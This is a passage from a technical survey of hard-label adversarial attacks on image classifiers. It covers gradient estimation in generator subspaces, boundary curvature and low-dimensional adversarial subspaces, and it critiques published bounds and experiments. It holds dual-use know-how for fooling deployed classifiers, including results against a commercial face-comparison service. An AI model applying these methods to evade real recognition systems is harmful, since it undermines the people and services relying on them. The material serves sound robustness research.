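Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the progressive-scale boundary attack (PSBA), looked more closely at how unevenly a map stretches. They call a map's stretch factor in a given direction its sensitivity. Let σ₁ be the sensitivity along the projected gradient and σ₂, …, σ_n the sensitivities in the perpendicular directions. A map with a large σ₁ moves probes further along the normal, which helps the estimate.

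For a linear map and a flat boundary, the earlier formula for independent probes shows by how much. Unequal sensitivities replace n with an effective number of dimensions:

cos ≈ ρ/√(1 + πn′/(2B)), with n′ = (σ₁² + … + σ_n²)/σ₁².

With n = 2,352 and 100 probes, the cosine is 0.16ρ if all the sensitivities are equal. If σ₁ is three times as large as the others, n′ is only 262 and the cosine rises to 0.44ρ.

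Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the expected estimate. At a boundary point it is

cos(E[ĝ], ∇S) ≥ ρ [1 − (n − 1)²δ²A²/(8σ₁²)],

A = δγ²/σ₁ + γσ̄/σ₁ + 1.58M/√(n − 1), with γ = M + L(σ_max + δM/2)²/(ρ‖∇S‖).

Here σ̄ is the root-mean-square sensitivity in the directions perpendicular to the gradient. (The proof seems to require M/ρ instead of M at the start of γ.) The bound improves as σ₁ rises and σ̄ falls. For sampling from the full space, it gives the constant of 1/2 mentioned earlier. If S and the map are both linear, A is zero and the bound equals ρ.

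They also bound the cosine of a single batch, with probability at least 1 − p. This adds a term for the scatter to A, which for a flat boundary and a linear map with equal sensitivities leaves

cos ≥ ρ [1 − n(n − 1) ln(n/p)/(4B)].

With 100 probes and p = 0.05, the right-hand side is positive only for n up to 9. For n = 2,352, a typical size in the experiments, making it positive takes about 15 million probes. The proof greatly overstates the scatter because it allows each component of a probe to be anywhere between −1 and 1, although a typical component has a size of only 1/√n.

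Both bounds assume that one column of J points along the projected gradient and that all the other columns are perpendicular to it. Without some such assumption, the expected estimate can point in the wrong direction. For a linear map and a flat boundary, the expected estimate points along JJᵀ∇S. If J doubles the first of two coordinates and leaves the second alone, and the gradient points along (1, 1), then the expected estimate points along (4, 1), which is 31 degrees off. Using more probes doesn't reduce this error.

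To test the assumption, Zhang and colleagues grouped columns with very similar directions and measured the cosines between the groups. The most common value was about zero. This supports the claim that the columns are mostly perpendicular, but random vectors in high dimensions are too. It doesn't show that any column points along the gradient. The assumption can hold for at most a limited set of gradients, because J is taken at a fixed point of the generator and is the same for every image, while the gradient changes from image to image.

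Another experiment tested the idea more directly. Using 10,000 probes per estimate, they compared the generator's mean squared cosine with the true gradient to its average over the perpendicular directions. The value for the gradient was clearly higher on all four datasets, so the trained generator favours the gradient's direction. They also used the true gradient to rescale the perpendicular part of each probe by up to 4% either way. The attack improved when they shrank that part and got worse when they enlarged it.

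### Why a best dimension exists

A subspace with more dimensions captures more of the gradient, but the same number of probes has to cover more directions. Zhang and colleagues derive the best number of dimensions, n, from their single-batch bound, by multiplying a ρ that rises with n by a factor that falls with n. Their argument has the right form, but the factor falls far too quickly to give a realistic n. The formula for the typical cosine, ρ/√(1 + πn/(2B)), is a better guide for choosing n.

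The table applies it to three invented subspaces, each contained in the next.

| Dimensions n | Captured share ρ | Cosine, 100 probes | Cosine, 10,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 2,352 | 0.30 | 0.049 | 0.26 |
| 9,408 | 0.50 | 0.041 | 0.32 |

With 100 probes, the middle subspace is best because the probes are spread too thinly across the largest one. With 10,000 probes, the scatter matters less and the largest subspace is best. The best choice changes from the middle subspace to the largest at about 2,500 probes.

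In general, the best subspace maximizes ρ²/(n + 2B/π). Adding a dimension helps if it holds more than this amount of the gradient's squared length. The threshold falls as B rises, so a larger budget justifies including directions that hold less of the gradient. An attack that sends bigger batches as it proceeds should therefore increase n.

The best number of dimensions need not lie strictly between the smallest and largest options. For example, if the gradient were concentrated in a few known directions and there were very few probes, the best subspace would contain little besides those directions.

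### Measured scales

PSBA searches for the best number of dimensions by trial. Its generator always takes 9,408 random numbers but can output grids of different sizes, which interpolation enlarges to the full image size. A 28 by 28 grid with three colours has 2,352 values, so the probes can span at most that many dimensions. The attacker starts with a 7 by 7 grid and runs ten attack steps on ten pairs of images, with 100 probes per step. The attacker then doubles the grid's width and repeats the test until the average perturbation stops getting smaller.

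Zhang and colleagues ran this search for nine network architectures on four datasets. The best grid was 28 by 28 in 24 of the 36 cases, and they describe the optimum as stable. But the best grid was 56 by 56 for eight of the nine networks on ImageNet, and also for a commercial face-comparison service.

The agreement on 28 by 28 may partly reflect how the data were prepared. The MNIST digits, originally 28 by 28, and the CIFAR-10 photographs, originally 32 by 32, were enlarged to 224 by 224 before the target networks were trained. The best grid for these datasets is therefore about the size of the original images.

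The measured optimum is also evidence of how gradients are spread over frequencies. If the formula for a linear subspace holds, a 28 by 28 grid can beat a 14 by 14 grid at 100 probes only if ρ is at least 1.9 times as large. Each added dimension must then hold, on average, at least 90% as much of the gradient's squared length as each original one. The gradient would therefore have to be spread fairly evenly over the frequencies that the 28 by 28 grid can represent, though it may well be weak at high frequencies, as Zhang and colleagues found for several networks.

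Their tests on a fixed generator are the clearest evidence that the scale itself matters. The generator with the full 224 by 224 output performed almost the worst of all the sizes. Keeping only the low frequencies of its outputs, without retraining it, improved the attack considerably, and an intermediate cutoff worked best. Every search used batches of 100 probes, so the experiments did not test the prediction that the best n rises with B.

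### Measured cosines and attack results

Cosines between the estimated and true gradients were small in the 2021 experiments. Li and colleagues attacked an 18-layer residual network on four datasets, using 50 pairs of images from each. The axes of their cosine plots run to about 0.03 for ImageNet, 0.10 for CIFAR-10, 0.15 for MNIST and 0.20 for CelebA. If the batches had about 100 probes, a cosine of 0.03 from a linear subspace of 9,408 dimensions would mean a ρ of about 0.36, less than the 0.5 in QEBA's example. Attacks with higher cosines generally reached small perturbations sooner.

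The GAN gave the most uneven results. On CelebA, where the task was to change whether the network classified a mouth as slightly open, it reduced the average perturbation length to 3.9 within a few hundred queries. The other attacks with a projection needed more than 1,000 queries, and HopSkipJumpAttack needed over 10,000. On datasets with more complicated gradients, the GAN stopped improving after relatively few queries. Li and colleagues suspect that its training was unstable. Outputs too similar to one another would also produce this pattern, since the estimate would improve quickly and then level off.

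The autoencoders were more consistent, and Li and colleagues report that these projections beat QEBA in many cases. The later comparison by Zhang and colleagues is less favourable to the autoencoders. It tested each attack on the same type of network and gives the share of 50 pairs for which the attack got within a set distance after 2,000 queries. The table converts the distances from mean squared errors.

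| Dataset | Length below | Full space | Interpolated subspace | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | PSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.8 | 2% | 60% | 46% | 58% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 26% | 82% | 76% | 82% | 94% |
| CelebA | 3.9 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 46% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 38.8 | 24% | 54% | 44% | 28% | 54% |

QEBA's interpolated subspace needs no training, yet it matched or beat both autoencoders on every dataset. On CelebA, the plain autoencoder did no better than sampling from the full space. PSBA led on three datasets but tied with interpolation on ImageNet, the hardest of the four. With 10,000 queries, PSBA's success rate on ImageNet was 98%, compared with 100% for interpolation and 96% for the full space.

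It's hard to tell how much of PSBA's lead came from the trained generator. Zhang and colleagues tuned the grid size for their own attack and for a rival evolutionary attack, but they don't mention tuning it for QEBA. Plain interpolation from a 28 by 28 grid might have reduced that lead. Enlarging the small images also put the full-space attack at a disadvantage. The flat-boundary formula gives a cosine of 0.14 for 100 probes in the original 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.021 in the 150,528 dimensions of the enlarged image.

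The maps transferred to an unfamiliar target when Li and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet gradients to attack a commercial face-comparison service, with 40 pairs of faces. All six attacks that used a projection, linear or nonlinear, reached smaller perturbations than HopSkipJumpAttack for the same number of queries. The nonlinear ones improved faster early on but ended with slightly larger perturbations than the linear ones.

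### Estimating the normal in a generator's latent space

A more recent attack estimates the normal without returning to the input space. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use an autoencoder trained on images, so they need no reference classifiers to supply gradients. The encoder turns the original image x into a vector z_s in the autoencoder's latent space, the n-dimensional space of its compressed lists. For any other latent vector y, the attack adds the difference between two decoded images to the original:

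x + G(y) − G(z_s),

where G is the decoder. Khine and colleagues call this difference a chord, because it connects two points on the curved surface formed by the decoder's outputs.

At a latent vector y_b whose image lies on the decision boundary, the attack draws Gaussian vectors u, queries the classifier with the images decoded from y_b + δu, and averages the vectors u multiplied by their labels. This average estimates the direction of Jᵀ∇S in the latent space, where J is the decoder's Jacobian at y_b. A small step in this direction changes the image by roughly JJᵀ∇S, so unequal stretching by the decoder can turn the change away from the true gradient here too. Unlike NonLinear-BA, the attack scales the random vectors by δ before decoding, so a smooth decoder behaves like a linear map when δ is small.

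The attack then searches for a closer boundary point along a semicircle in the latent space, a method taken from CGBA, an earlier attack on pixels. Khine and colleagues chose it because a straight-line search relies on the boundary being nearly flat.

Decoders lose fine texture, so an attack that submits G(y) itself changes the image even before it adds any perturbation. Adding the chord G(y) − G(z_s) to the original image avoids this, because the perturbation is then zero at y = z_s and the image keeps its original texture.

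Khine and colleagues also argue that chords double the search space from n to 2n dimensions. Their theorem proves only that the set of all chords has at most 2n dimensions. That set includes chords between any two decoder outputs, but an attack on one image fixes one endpoint at G(z_s). The available perturbations therefore form a shifted copy of the decoder's output surface, which has at most n dimensions. Near a boundary point, the probes can still detect only the part of the gradient that lies in the n directions spanned by J.

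In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the reported perturbations were six times smaller than those of the best earlier methods. After 5,000 queries, the structural similarity between the original and altered images was above 0.99, where 1 means identical, and a learned measure of perceptual distance was below 0.01, where 0 means identical. An autoencoder trained only on ImageNet also worked for photographs of places and for faces, and the attack succeeded against networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The smaller perturbations are only indirect evidence of a better normal estimate, because the semicircular search and the chords also affect their size.

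## The curvature eigenvalues of real boundaries and their effect on an estimate

The bounds on the curvature error depend on a single number, L, which must be large enough for the sharpest bend in any direction. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the boundary has 150,527 principal curvatures at each point, and they can differ widely. Measurements on trained networks show that most of them are close to zero, which helps explain why attacks work with probes far longer than the proofs allow.

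### Computing principal curvatures

With ν again the unit normal at a boundary point, the principal curvatures there are the eigenvalues of

G = PHP / ‖∇S‖, with P = I − ννᵀ,

leaving out the one zero that belongs to ν itself. P removes a vector's component along the normal and leaves tangent vectors unchanged.

For the 224 by 224 image, H has about 23 billion entries, but nobody needs to write them down. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along v, so two gradients are enough to approximate it:

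Hv ≈ (∇S(z + εv) − ∇S(z)) / ε.

Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by G turns it towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, because each multiplication stretches that component the most.

The average curvature is even easier to estimate. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) averages vᵀGv over random unit vectors v. Each principal direction accounts for 1/d of v's squared length on average, so the result is the sum of the curvatures divided by d. These estimates all require white-box access.

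In a network of rectified linear units, H is zero inside every linear piece, so curvature can be measured only with a finite step ε, and the result depends on ε. For the earlier example, S = x₂ + 0.2 max(0, x₁), a step of 0.1 from the kink gives a curvature of 2 and a step of 0.01 gives 20. Paiton and colleagues avoid the problem by training networks with exponential linear units, which replace the corner with a smooth curve. They call these units twice differentiable, although the second derivative still jumps at zero. The slope is continuous, so the gradient of S no longer jumps and a finite L can exist near the boundary point. The change had little effect on accuracy.

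They also compare the curvature formulas in earlier papers. One version omits the division by the gradient's length. Another, in a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, builds P from the raw gradient instead of the unit normal, which is correct only if the gradient has length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print P the same way. On test spheres where every curvature should have been 0.1, the thesis formula's average error reached about 150,000. The faulty P still leaves tangent vectors unchanged, so most of the error probably comes from a single false eigenvalue along the normal.

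Paiton and colleagues argue that projecting the Hessian cannot give the boundary's curvature, and they describe the boundary as the graph of a function instead. But the projection formula appears, up to sign, in their own derivation, so the two methods should agree when the projection is done correctly.

### Mostly flat, with a few shared bends

Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two small convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 1,000 validation images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there. In both networks, the large majority of these curvatures were approximately zero. The rest were clearly positive or negative, with a bias towards negative values, which mean that the boundary bends away from the image.

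The average curvature had the same sign near 97% of the images for LeNet and 94% for Network in Network. That sign is negative according to the paper's text and algorithm, although one of its tables is labelled the other way round. Paiton and colleagues also found that the average curvature near natural images was mostly negative for ordinarily trained networks.

Part of this bias may come from the choice of boundary points. As Paiton and colleagues note, the boundary point nearest to an image can have a positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance D. Otherwise, the boundary would bend around the image and come closer somewhere else. Negative curvatures have no such limit.

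The boundary curves strongly along similar directions for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the leading principal directions at 100 training images and extracted the directions they had most in common. They then measured curvature along these shared directions at 1,000 boundary points near unseen images. On LeNet, the boundary curved far more along the first few shared directions than along random ones. The shared directions look like small patches of stripes.

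The newer measurements cover larger networks but fewer images. Paiton and colleagues computed curvatures for 50 CIFAR-10 test images on a 50-layer residual network. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. The average curvature was larger near adversarial examples than at boundary points between two test images. A much larger network gave similar results on ten images. (Training on adversarial examples flattened the boundary.)

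Depth alone can produce a few large curvatures. In the last layer of a network, the boundary between two classes is a plane. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), by Poole and colleagues, traces this plane back to the input of networks with random weights. Some principal curvatures of the resulting surface grow exponentially with the number of layers. This result is limited evidence about trained networks, but their curvature spectrum is similarly uneven.

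How a decision boundary looks also depends on the plane of the cross-section. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduce four cross-sections of a boundary near one image. The boundary is highly curved in two of them and flat in a third. In the fourth, which uses two random directions, it is far from the image.

The 2017 finding of flatness still supports newer work. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, cite it when they convert between two measures of distance to the boundary. They estimate the volume of a thin layer around the boundary and suggest that layers of different thickness could reveal its curvature. For a smooth surface, a formula published by Hermann Weyl in 1939 gives the volume of a layer extending ε to each side as

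V = 2ε (k₀ + ε²k₂/3 + ε⁴k₄/15 + …),

where k₀ is the size of the surface and the other coefficients depend on its curvature. The average curvature has no term of its own, because a bend that enlarges the layer on one side shrinks it equally on the other. A one-sided layer would include such a term, and the average turns out to matter most to a random probe.

### The loss has a different Hessian

Much of the literature on curvature and robustness concerns the curvature of the loss or the scores rather than that of the decision boundary. Sun (2025) points out in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* that researchers report this curvature most often, and that they can get it by differentiating the network. Paiton and colleagues find that a 2019 paper also substitutes this curvature for the boundary's. More recently, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* uses the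 largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian to estimate the boundary's curvature. By this measure, the paper's attack passes through regions of higher curvature than a rival attack does.

With two classes, it's easy to see what this eigenvalue measures. If S is the difference between the raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^S). Differentiating twice gives, at the boundary,

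H_loss = ½H + ¼∇S∇Sᵀ.

The last term remains even when the boundary is flat. For S = 10x₂, both H and the boundary's curvature are zero, but the loss Hessian has an eigenvalue of 25 along the normal. A larger eigenvalue may therefore reflect only steeper changes in the network's scores, rather than a more curved boundary.

The correct curvatures can still be computed from the loss. In the two-class case, the Hessian of the loss restricted to tangent directions is ½H, and the gradient of the loss is ½∇S. Dividing the restricted Hessian by the length of the gradient gives the curvatures. With more than two classes, the remaining scores add further terms.

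### A random probe responds to the average

Let κ₁, …, κ_{d−1} be the principal curvatures, and let t₁, …, t_{d−1} be the components of a probe direction u along the corresponding principal directions. To second order, and leaving out small terms that involve the normal component β twice, the label is the sign of

β + (δ/2) q, with q = κ₁t₁² + κ₂t₂² + … + κ_{d−1}t_{d−1}².

Each t² averages 1/d, so q averages the sum of the curvatures divided by d, which we write as κ̄. The sharpest curvature largely determines L but adds only 1/d of its value to κ̄.

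The expected estimate still points along the normal. Reversing all the tangent components of a probe leaves q unchanged, so βν + w and βν − w have the same label and their tangent parts cancel in the average. But curvature shortens the expected estimate, which makes it harder to distinguish from the random scatter of a finite batch.

The Hessian also contains a term linking the normal to the tangent directions, which does change sign under the reversal. This term multiplies β by a factor very close to 1, so its effect is tiny. In the sphere example below, with a probe radius of half a percent of r, it could tilt the expected estimate by less than a thousandth of a degree. Third-order terms, which describe how the curvature changes along the boundary, can also tilt the estimate. But curvature alone can't produce the worst case in the published proofs, where the labels near the equator follow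 the sign of one tangent component.

A sphere shows how much signal is lost. Suppose the original image is inside a sphere of radius r, and the classifier gives the wrong label everywhere outside it. All the principal curvatures are 1/r, and a probe gets the label +1 exactly when β is greater than −δ/(2r). This is the same as a flat boundary with the starting point a distance h = δ²/(2r) past it. The earlier offset ratio a = h√d/δ becomes

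a = √d δ/(2r),

and the cosine falls by the same factor as before, e^(−a²/2). With d = 150,528 and δ equal to half a percent of r, a is 0.97 and the estimate loses 38% of its cosine.

| Probe radius δ | Labels of +1 | Cosine kept on the sphere | After subtracting the average label | Guaranteed by the worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 r | 58% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.003 r | 72% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
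| 0.005 r | 83% | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 r | 97% | 0.15 | 0.48 | – |

The last column comes from Lemma 1 of Li and colleagues, which assumes that every doubtful label is wrong. On the sphere, all the doubtful labels are +1, so half of them are right and their contributions along the normal cancel. Half the cosine therefore remains on the sphere at the radius where the worst-case guarantee reaches zero.

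The sphere acts like an offset, so the attacker can cancel its effect by starting the probes slightly inside it, where the labels split evenly. For a boundary with negative average curvature, the best starting point is slightly past the boundary, where bisection already tends to end. This correction works only while the second-order description holds. With negative average curvature, most long probes should keep the original label, but in the test by Rahmati and colleagues the longest ones all landed on the adversarial side.

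### When the curvatures differ

For a general spectrum, 1/r in the formula becomes the average curvature, so a = √d δκ̄/2. Individual probes also vary, because each has a different mix of principal directions. If many directions contribute, the offset ratio varies between probes with a standard deviation of about b = δκ_rms/√2, where κ_rms is the root-mean-square curvature. The cosine then falls by a factor of

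e^(−a²/(2(1 + b²))) / √(1 + b²).

The formula for a contains √d and the formula for b does not, so in high dimensions the average curvature usually matters much more than the spread. For example, if half the curvatures are 1/r and the other half are −1/r, the average is zero, and even a probe of length r keeps 82% of the cosine. A sphere of radius r has the same L, but there a probe of length 0.01r keeps only 15%.

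A few sharply curved directions have even less effect. If k directions have curvature 1/r and the others are flat, a is k/d times its value for the sphere. With 100 such directions in 150,528 dimensions and δ = 0.005r, a is 0.0006. The probes would have to be about 7.5r long to lose as much as probes of length 0.005r lose on the sphere.

At the nearest boundary point, no curvature can exceed 1/D, so the average κ̄ can't either, which also helps the attacker. As HopSkipJumpAttack approaches this point, its recommended probe radius approaches D/d, and a is then at most 1/(2√d), so positive curvature has almost no effect on its estimate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used much longer probes on CIFAR-10, 0.55 times D, for which a could be as high as 15. Their attack still worked, which suggests that the average curvature was far below the limit.

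### Curvature estimates from labels

Sun estimates the boundary's curvature from labels alone. The method builds on CGBA's semicircular search in the plane through the original image, the current boundary point and a point in the direction of the estimated normal. Sun finds a second boundary point in that plane, assumes that a circle passes through both boundary points, and runs another search to find the circle's curvature. The result is the curvature multiplied by the distance between the original image and the first boundary point.

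The estimates are large for targeted attacks on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. At distances of 30 to 40, the logarithm averages 3.24. (It must be a natural logarithm, because Sun discarded values above 1,000, and some averages exceed 3, the base-10 logarithm of 1,000.) The typical radius of curvature is therefore about 1/26 of the distance, or 1.4. For untargeted attacks at the same distances, the average is −0.89, so the typical radius is more than twice the distance.

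The targeted attack could not work if the boundary curved in every direction as sharply as in the planes Sun measured, so the boundary must be much flatter on average. The CGBA probes have a standard deviation of 0.0002 per colour value, so a probe for a 224 by 224 image has a length of about 0.078. On a sphere of radius 1.4, a would be about 11 and nearly every probe would get the same label. Keeping a below 1 requires an average radius of curvature above 15. The attack draws its probes from a low-frequency subspace, which might halve these figures but would not change the conclusion.

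Those planes may also exaggerate the curvature. By Meusnier's theorem, a plane that cuts a surface obliquely gives a sharper curve than one that contains the surface normal, by a factor of one over the cosine of the angle between the surface normal and the curve's normal in the plane. A poor estimate of the surface normal is likely to make the plane oblique. In one of Sun's tests on CIFAR-10, raising the initial number of probes from 10 to 40 lowered the typical curvature estimate from 6.0 to 4.4. Sun suggests that better normals point towards flatter regions, but less oblique planes would produce the same drop. The gap between targeted and untargeted boundaries could have the same cause, if the planes in targeted attacks are more oblique.

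### The informative directions are often the curved ones

An attack that samples from a small subspace loses some of the protection of averaging. Inside a subspace with n dimensions and captured share ρ, the offset ratio is

a = √n δκ̄_V / (2ρ),

where κ̄_V is the average curvature over the tangent directions in the subspace. In a random subspace, κ̄_V is typically close to κ̄ and ρ is about √(n/d), so a is the same as for the full space. A subspace that contains all the curved directions has a higher average, and a is then √(d/n)/ρ times as large as for the full space.

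Fawzi and colleagues provide the numbers for an example. They formed a subspace from the 200 most widely shared curved directions on CIFAR-10 and measured how much of various vectors lies inside it:

| Vector | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for random noise is about what is expected for a subspace with 200 of the 3,072 dimensions. The smallest adversarial perturbation points along the normal to the boundary, so its value is the captured share ρ. On LeNet, the curved subspace therefore contains 41% of the gradient's squared length, though it has only 6.5% of the dimensions. Noise inside this subspace also changed LeNet's labels much more often than noise perpendicular to it.

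By the flat-boundary formula, sampling from this subspace would multiply the cosine on LeNet by 2.5. But if the subspace contained all the curvature, a would be 6.1 times as large as for full-space probes of the same length. If each of the 200 directions had curvature 1/r, full-space probes would reach a = 1 at a length of 0.55 r and subspace probes at 0.09 r.

The attacker can offset most of this loss by using shorter probes. A probe in the subspace moves further along the normal than a full-space probe of the same length, so the attacker can make it 60% shorter and still tolerate the same error in the starting point. At that length, a is only 1/ρ², or 2.4, times its full-space value. The curved subspace is therefore a serious problem mainly when the attacker keeps the old probe radius or the subspace captures little of the gradient.

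In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found a similar overlap on several convolutional networks. For each class, they moved images from other classes to the boundary, averaged the Hessians of S there and ranked the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. They then kept only the images' components along chosen eigenvectors. In many cases, relatively few of the most curved directions were enough for the network to classify the images about as well as before. The flattest directions were much less useful.

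They also measured what fraction of an adversarial perturbation's length lies in the same subspaces. For three kinds of attack, this fraction followed the same pattern as the accuracy. Attacks confined to a subspace that was useless for classification needed much larger perturbations. They reproduced the accuracy results using a basis built from many adversarial perturbations, without any second derivatives.

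This overlap may have a simple explanation. If S were quadratic, the gradients at two images x and y would differ by H(x − y), so gradients would vary most along directions with large eigenvalues, provided the images vary there too. This would also link the curvature spectrum to the gradient covariance spectrum. Jetley and colleagues observed something close to this. Along a strongly curved direction, a class score is often roughly symmetric about some point and rises or falls steadily on both sides, so a score that curves near that point is steep further away.

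Their ranking measures boundary curvature only imperfectly, however, because they neither restrict the Hessians to tangent directions nor divide them by the gradient's length. An eigenvector can therefore rank high because the score curves along the normal, even though that curvature doesn't bend the boundary. Averaging the Hessians also hides bends that differ between images.

Paiton and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring curvature at individual boundary points. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary crossing, then for the nearest crossing in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The boundary curved notably more inside the subspace formed by these directions than inside random subspaces. This is expected, because averaging always keeps the curvature along a random direction close to κ̄. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature inside these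 adversarial subspaces also tended to be negative, so positive and negative curvatures did not fully cancel there.

The distances to these crossings show that the boundary near an image is not a single flat surface. On an ordinarily trained network, the nearest crossing is typically about 0.1 away, and for nearly 90% of the correctly classified images, a perturbation of length 0.25 along even the tenth direction changes the label. If a flat boundary lies at distance D and mutually perpendicular directions cross it at distances D₁, D₂ and so on, the squared ratios (D/D₁)², (D/D₂)², … sum to at most 1. For a typical image, the first ten directions give a sum of at least 1.6.

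The extra crossings could come from curvature or from the flat boundaries of several rival classes. In either case, they affect full-space probes much less than probes confined to these directions. Paiton and colleagues found 50 such directions for every image they tested. A random full-space probe on CIFAR-10 has only about 13% of its length in a 50-dimensional subspace.

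## How shared gradient directions limit attacks confined to a few dimensions

If the perturbation must stay in the subspace, the captured share ρ limits even an attacker with full knowledge of the model. For a flat boundary at distance D, the shortest perturbation within the subspace that crosses it follows the projected gradient and has length D/ρ. An attack that uses the same subspace for every image therefore depends on how ρ varies between images, and so on how much their gradients share directions.

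### Random subspaces

In a random subspace of n dimensions, ρ² averages n/d, so the nearest crossing is typically √(d/n) times D away. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi and colleagues call this semi-random noise, because the attacker chooses the best perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace. The typical distance is √d times D when n = 1, which is the law for random noise, and D when n = d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it falls from 388 D with one random dimension to about 123 D with ten, and to 10 D with 1% of the dimensions.

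For curved boundaries, the law holds up to constants if the smallest radius of curvature is at least about 5d/n times D. That is roughly 500 D for n = d/100, compared with 750,000 D for a single random direction. Here, the radius of curvature at a point is the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits on either side of it. Unlike a principal curvature, it also depends on bends elsewhere in the boundary that would cut into the ball. Corners where the boundaries of several classes meet don't affect the condition, because it applies to each pair of classes separately.

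Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on 1,000 images per network, with a new random subspace for each image. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the measured distance divided by √(d/n) D. The last column gives the standard deviation that chance alone would produce on a flat boundary.

| Network and data | n = d/16 | n = d/100 | Chance, n = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 0.33 |
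| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 0.02 |

The averages are close to 1 even in small subspaces. On ImageNet, however, the distances vary three to four times as much as on a flat boundary, and the crossings are about 4% further away. The extra distance could come from either boundaries that bend slightly away from the image or a search that sometimes misses the nearest crossing.

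### Subspaces built from many gradients

In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) ask when a single subspace works for most inputs. They call a subspace adversarially viable if ρ is at least a threshold α for all but a share q of the inputs. They consider two-class classifiers and attacks that move inputs from one class to the other. Their ρ uses the gradient at the original input instead of at a boundary point, which makes no difference if S is linear.

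Random subspaces are viable with α = √(n/d) − t and q = 2e^(−t²d/2), for any t between 0 and √(n/d). For the 224 by 224 image and n = d/16, setting t = 0.01 gives a captured share of at least 0.24 for all but 0.1% of inputs. The lemma gives no useful bound for a single random vector, because q exceeds 1 for every allowed t.

A subspace built from gradients can do much better if the inputs share directions. Take the n leading eigenvectors of the gradient covariance matrix, and let s be the sum of their eigenvalues. If all the gradient directions have length 1 and nobody subtracts their mean, the d eigenvalues add up to 1, so s is a share of the total. The theorem is that

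q ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − α²), for any α below √s.

As with QEBA's principal components, the average of ρ² over the inputs is s. If a share q of inputs has ρ below α, then ρ² is below α² for those inputs and at most 1 for the rest, so s ≤ qα² + (1 − q). Rearranging this inequality proves the bound.

With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the bound is 0.1/0.75, so at most about 13% of inputs have a captured share below 0.5. On flat boundaries, the other 87% or more would need a perturbation no longer than 2D. In the worst case, which is an odd one, 13% of inputs have a captured share just under 0.5 and the subspace contains the whole gradient of every other input.

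| Share of the eigenvalues s | Inputs with ρ below 0.5 | Inputs with ρ below 0.3 | Inputs with ρ below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | at most 13% | at most 11% | at most 10% |
| 0.5 | at most 67% | at most 55% | at most 51% |
| 0.25 | no guarantee | at most 82% | at most 76% |

The last row corresponds to the earlier QEBA example, and the theorem is weak there. It is consistent with a share 1 − s of the inputs having gradients entirely outside the subspace, no matter how low the threshold is.

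Dohmatob and colleagues call the matrix a covariance matrix, and in one place they subtract the mean gradient before computing it. With the mean subtracted, the theorem still holds for the sum of the leading eigenvalues, but not for their share of the total. For example, a linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so subtracting the mean leaves a matrix of zeros, even though all the gradients lie along a single direction.

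No n-dimensional subspace has an average ρ² above s, so at most a share s/α² of the inputs can have ρ of α or more, whichever subspace the attacker picks. For example, if the 100 leading eigenvalues add up to 0.01, at most 4% of inputs can have half or more of their gradient's length in any one 100-dimensional subspace.

### From captured share to fooling rate

The fooling rate of a subspace is the share of inputs whose label the attacker can change with a perturbation inside it of length at most ε, the budget. The attacker may choose a different perturbation for each input. Besides ρ, the rate depends on the margin,

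m = |S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖,

which is the distance to the boundary if S is linear. In that case an input is within reach exactly when m ≤ ρε.

If S is not linear, the gradient can change along the way. Suppose it has the Lipschitz constant L, and let r = ‖∇S‖/L as before, but now at the original input. After a step of length t along the projected gradient,

S ≥ ‖∇S‖ (ρt − m − t²/(2r)).

The possible loss t²/(2r) eventually grows faster than the linear gain ρt, so the guaranteed value peaks at t = ρr. It reaches zero by that point only if m ≤ ρ²r/2. In that case, the attacker crosses the boundary within a distance of 2m/ρ, twice the distance needed if the boundary were flat.

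Dohmatob and colleagues derive a lower bound on the fooling rate from this. Suppose the subspace is viable with threshold α and failure share q, and the gradient has length at least β for all but a share γ of inputs. Then for any budget ε up to αβ/L, the fooling rate is at least the share of inputs with m ≤ αε/2, minus q and γ. A strong gradient helps the attack because it allows a longer step before a change in the gradient can cancel the gain, and because it reduces the margin for a given difference between the scores.

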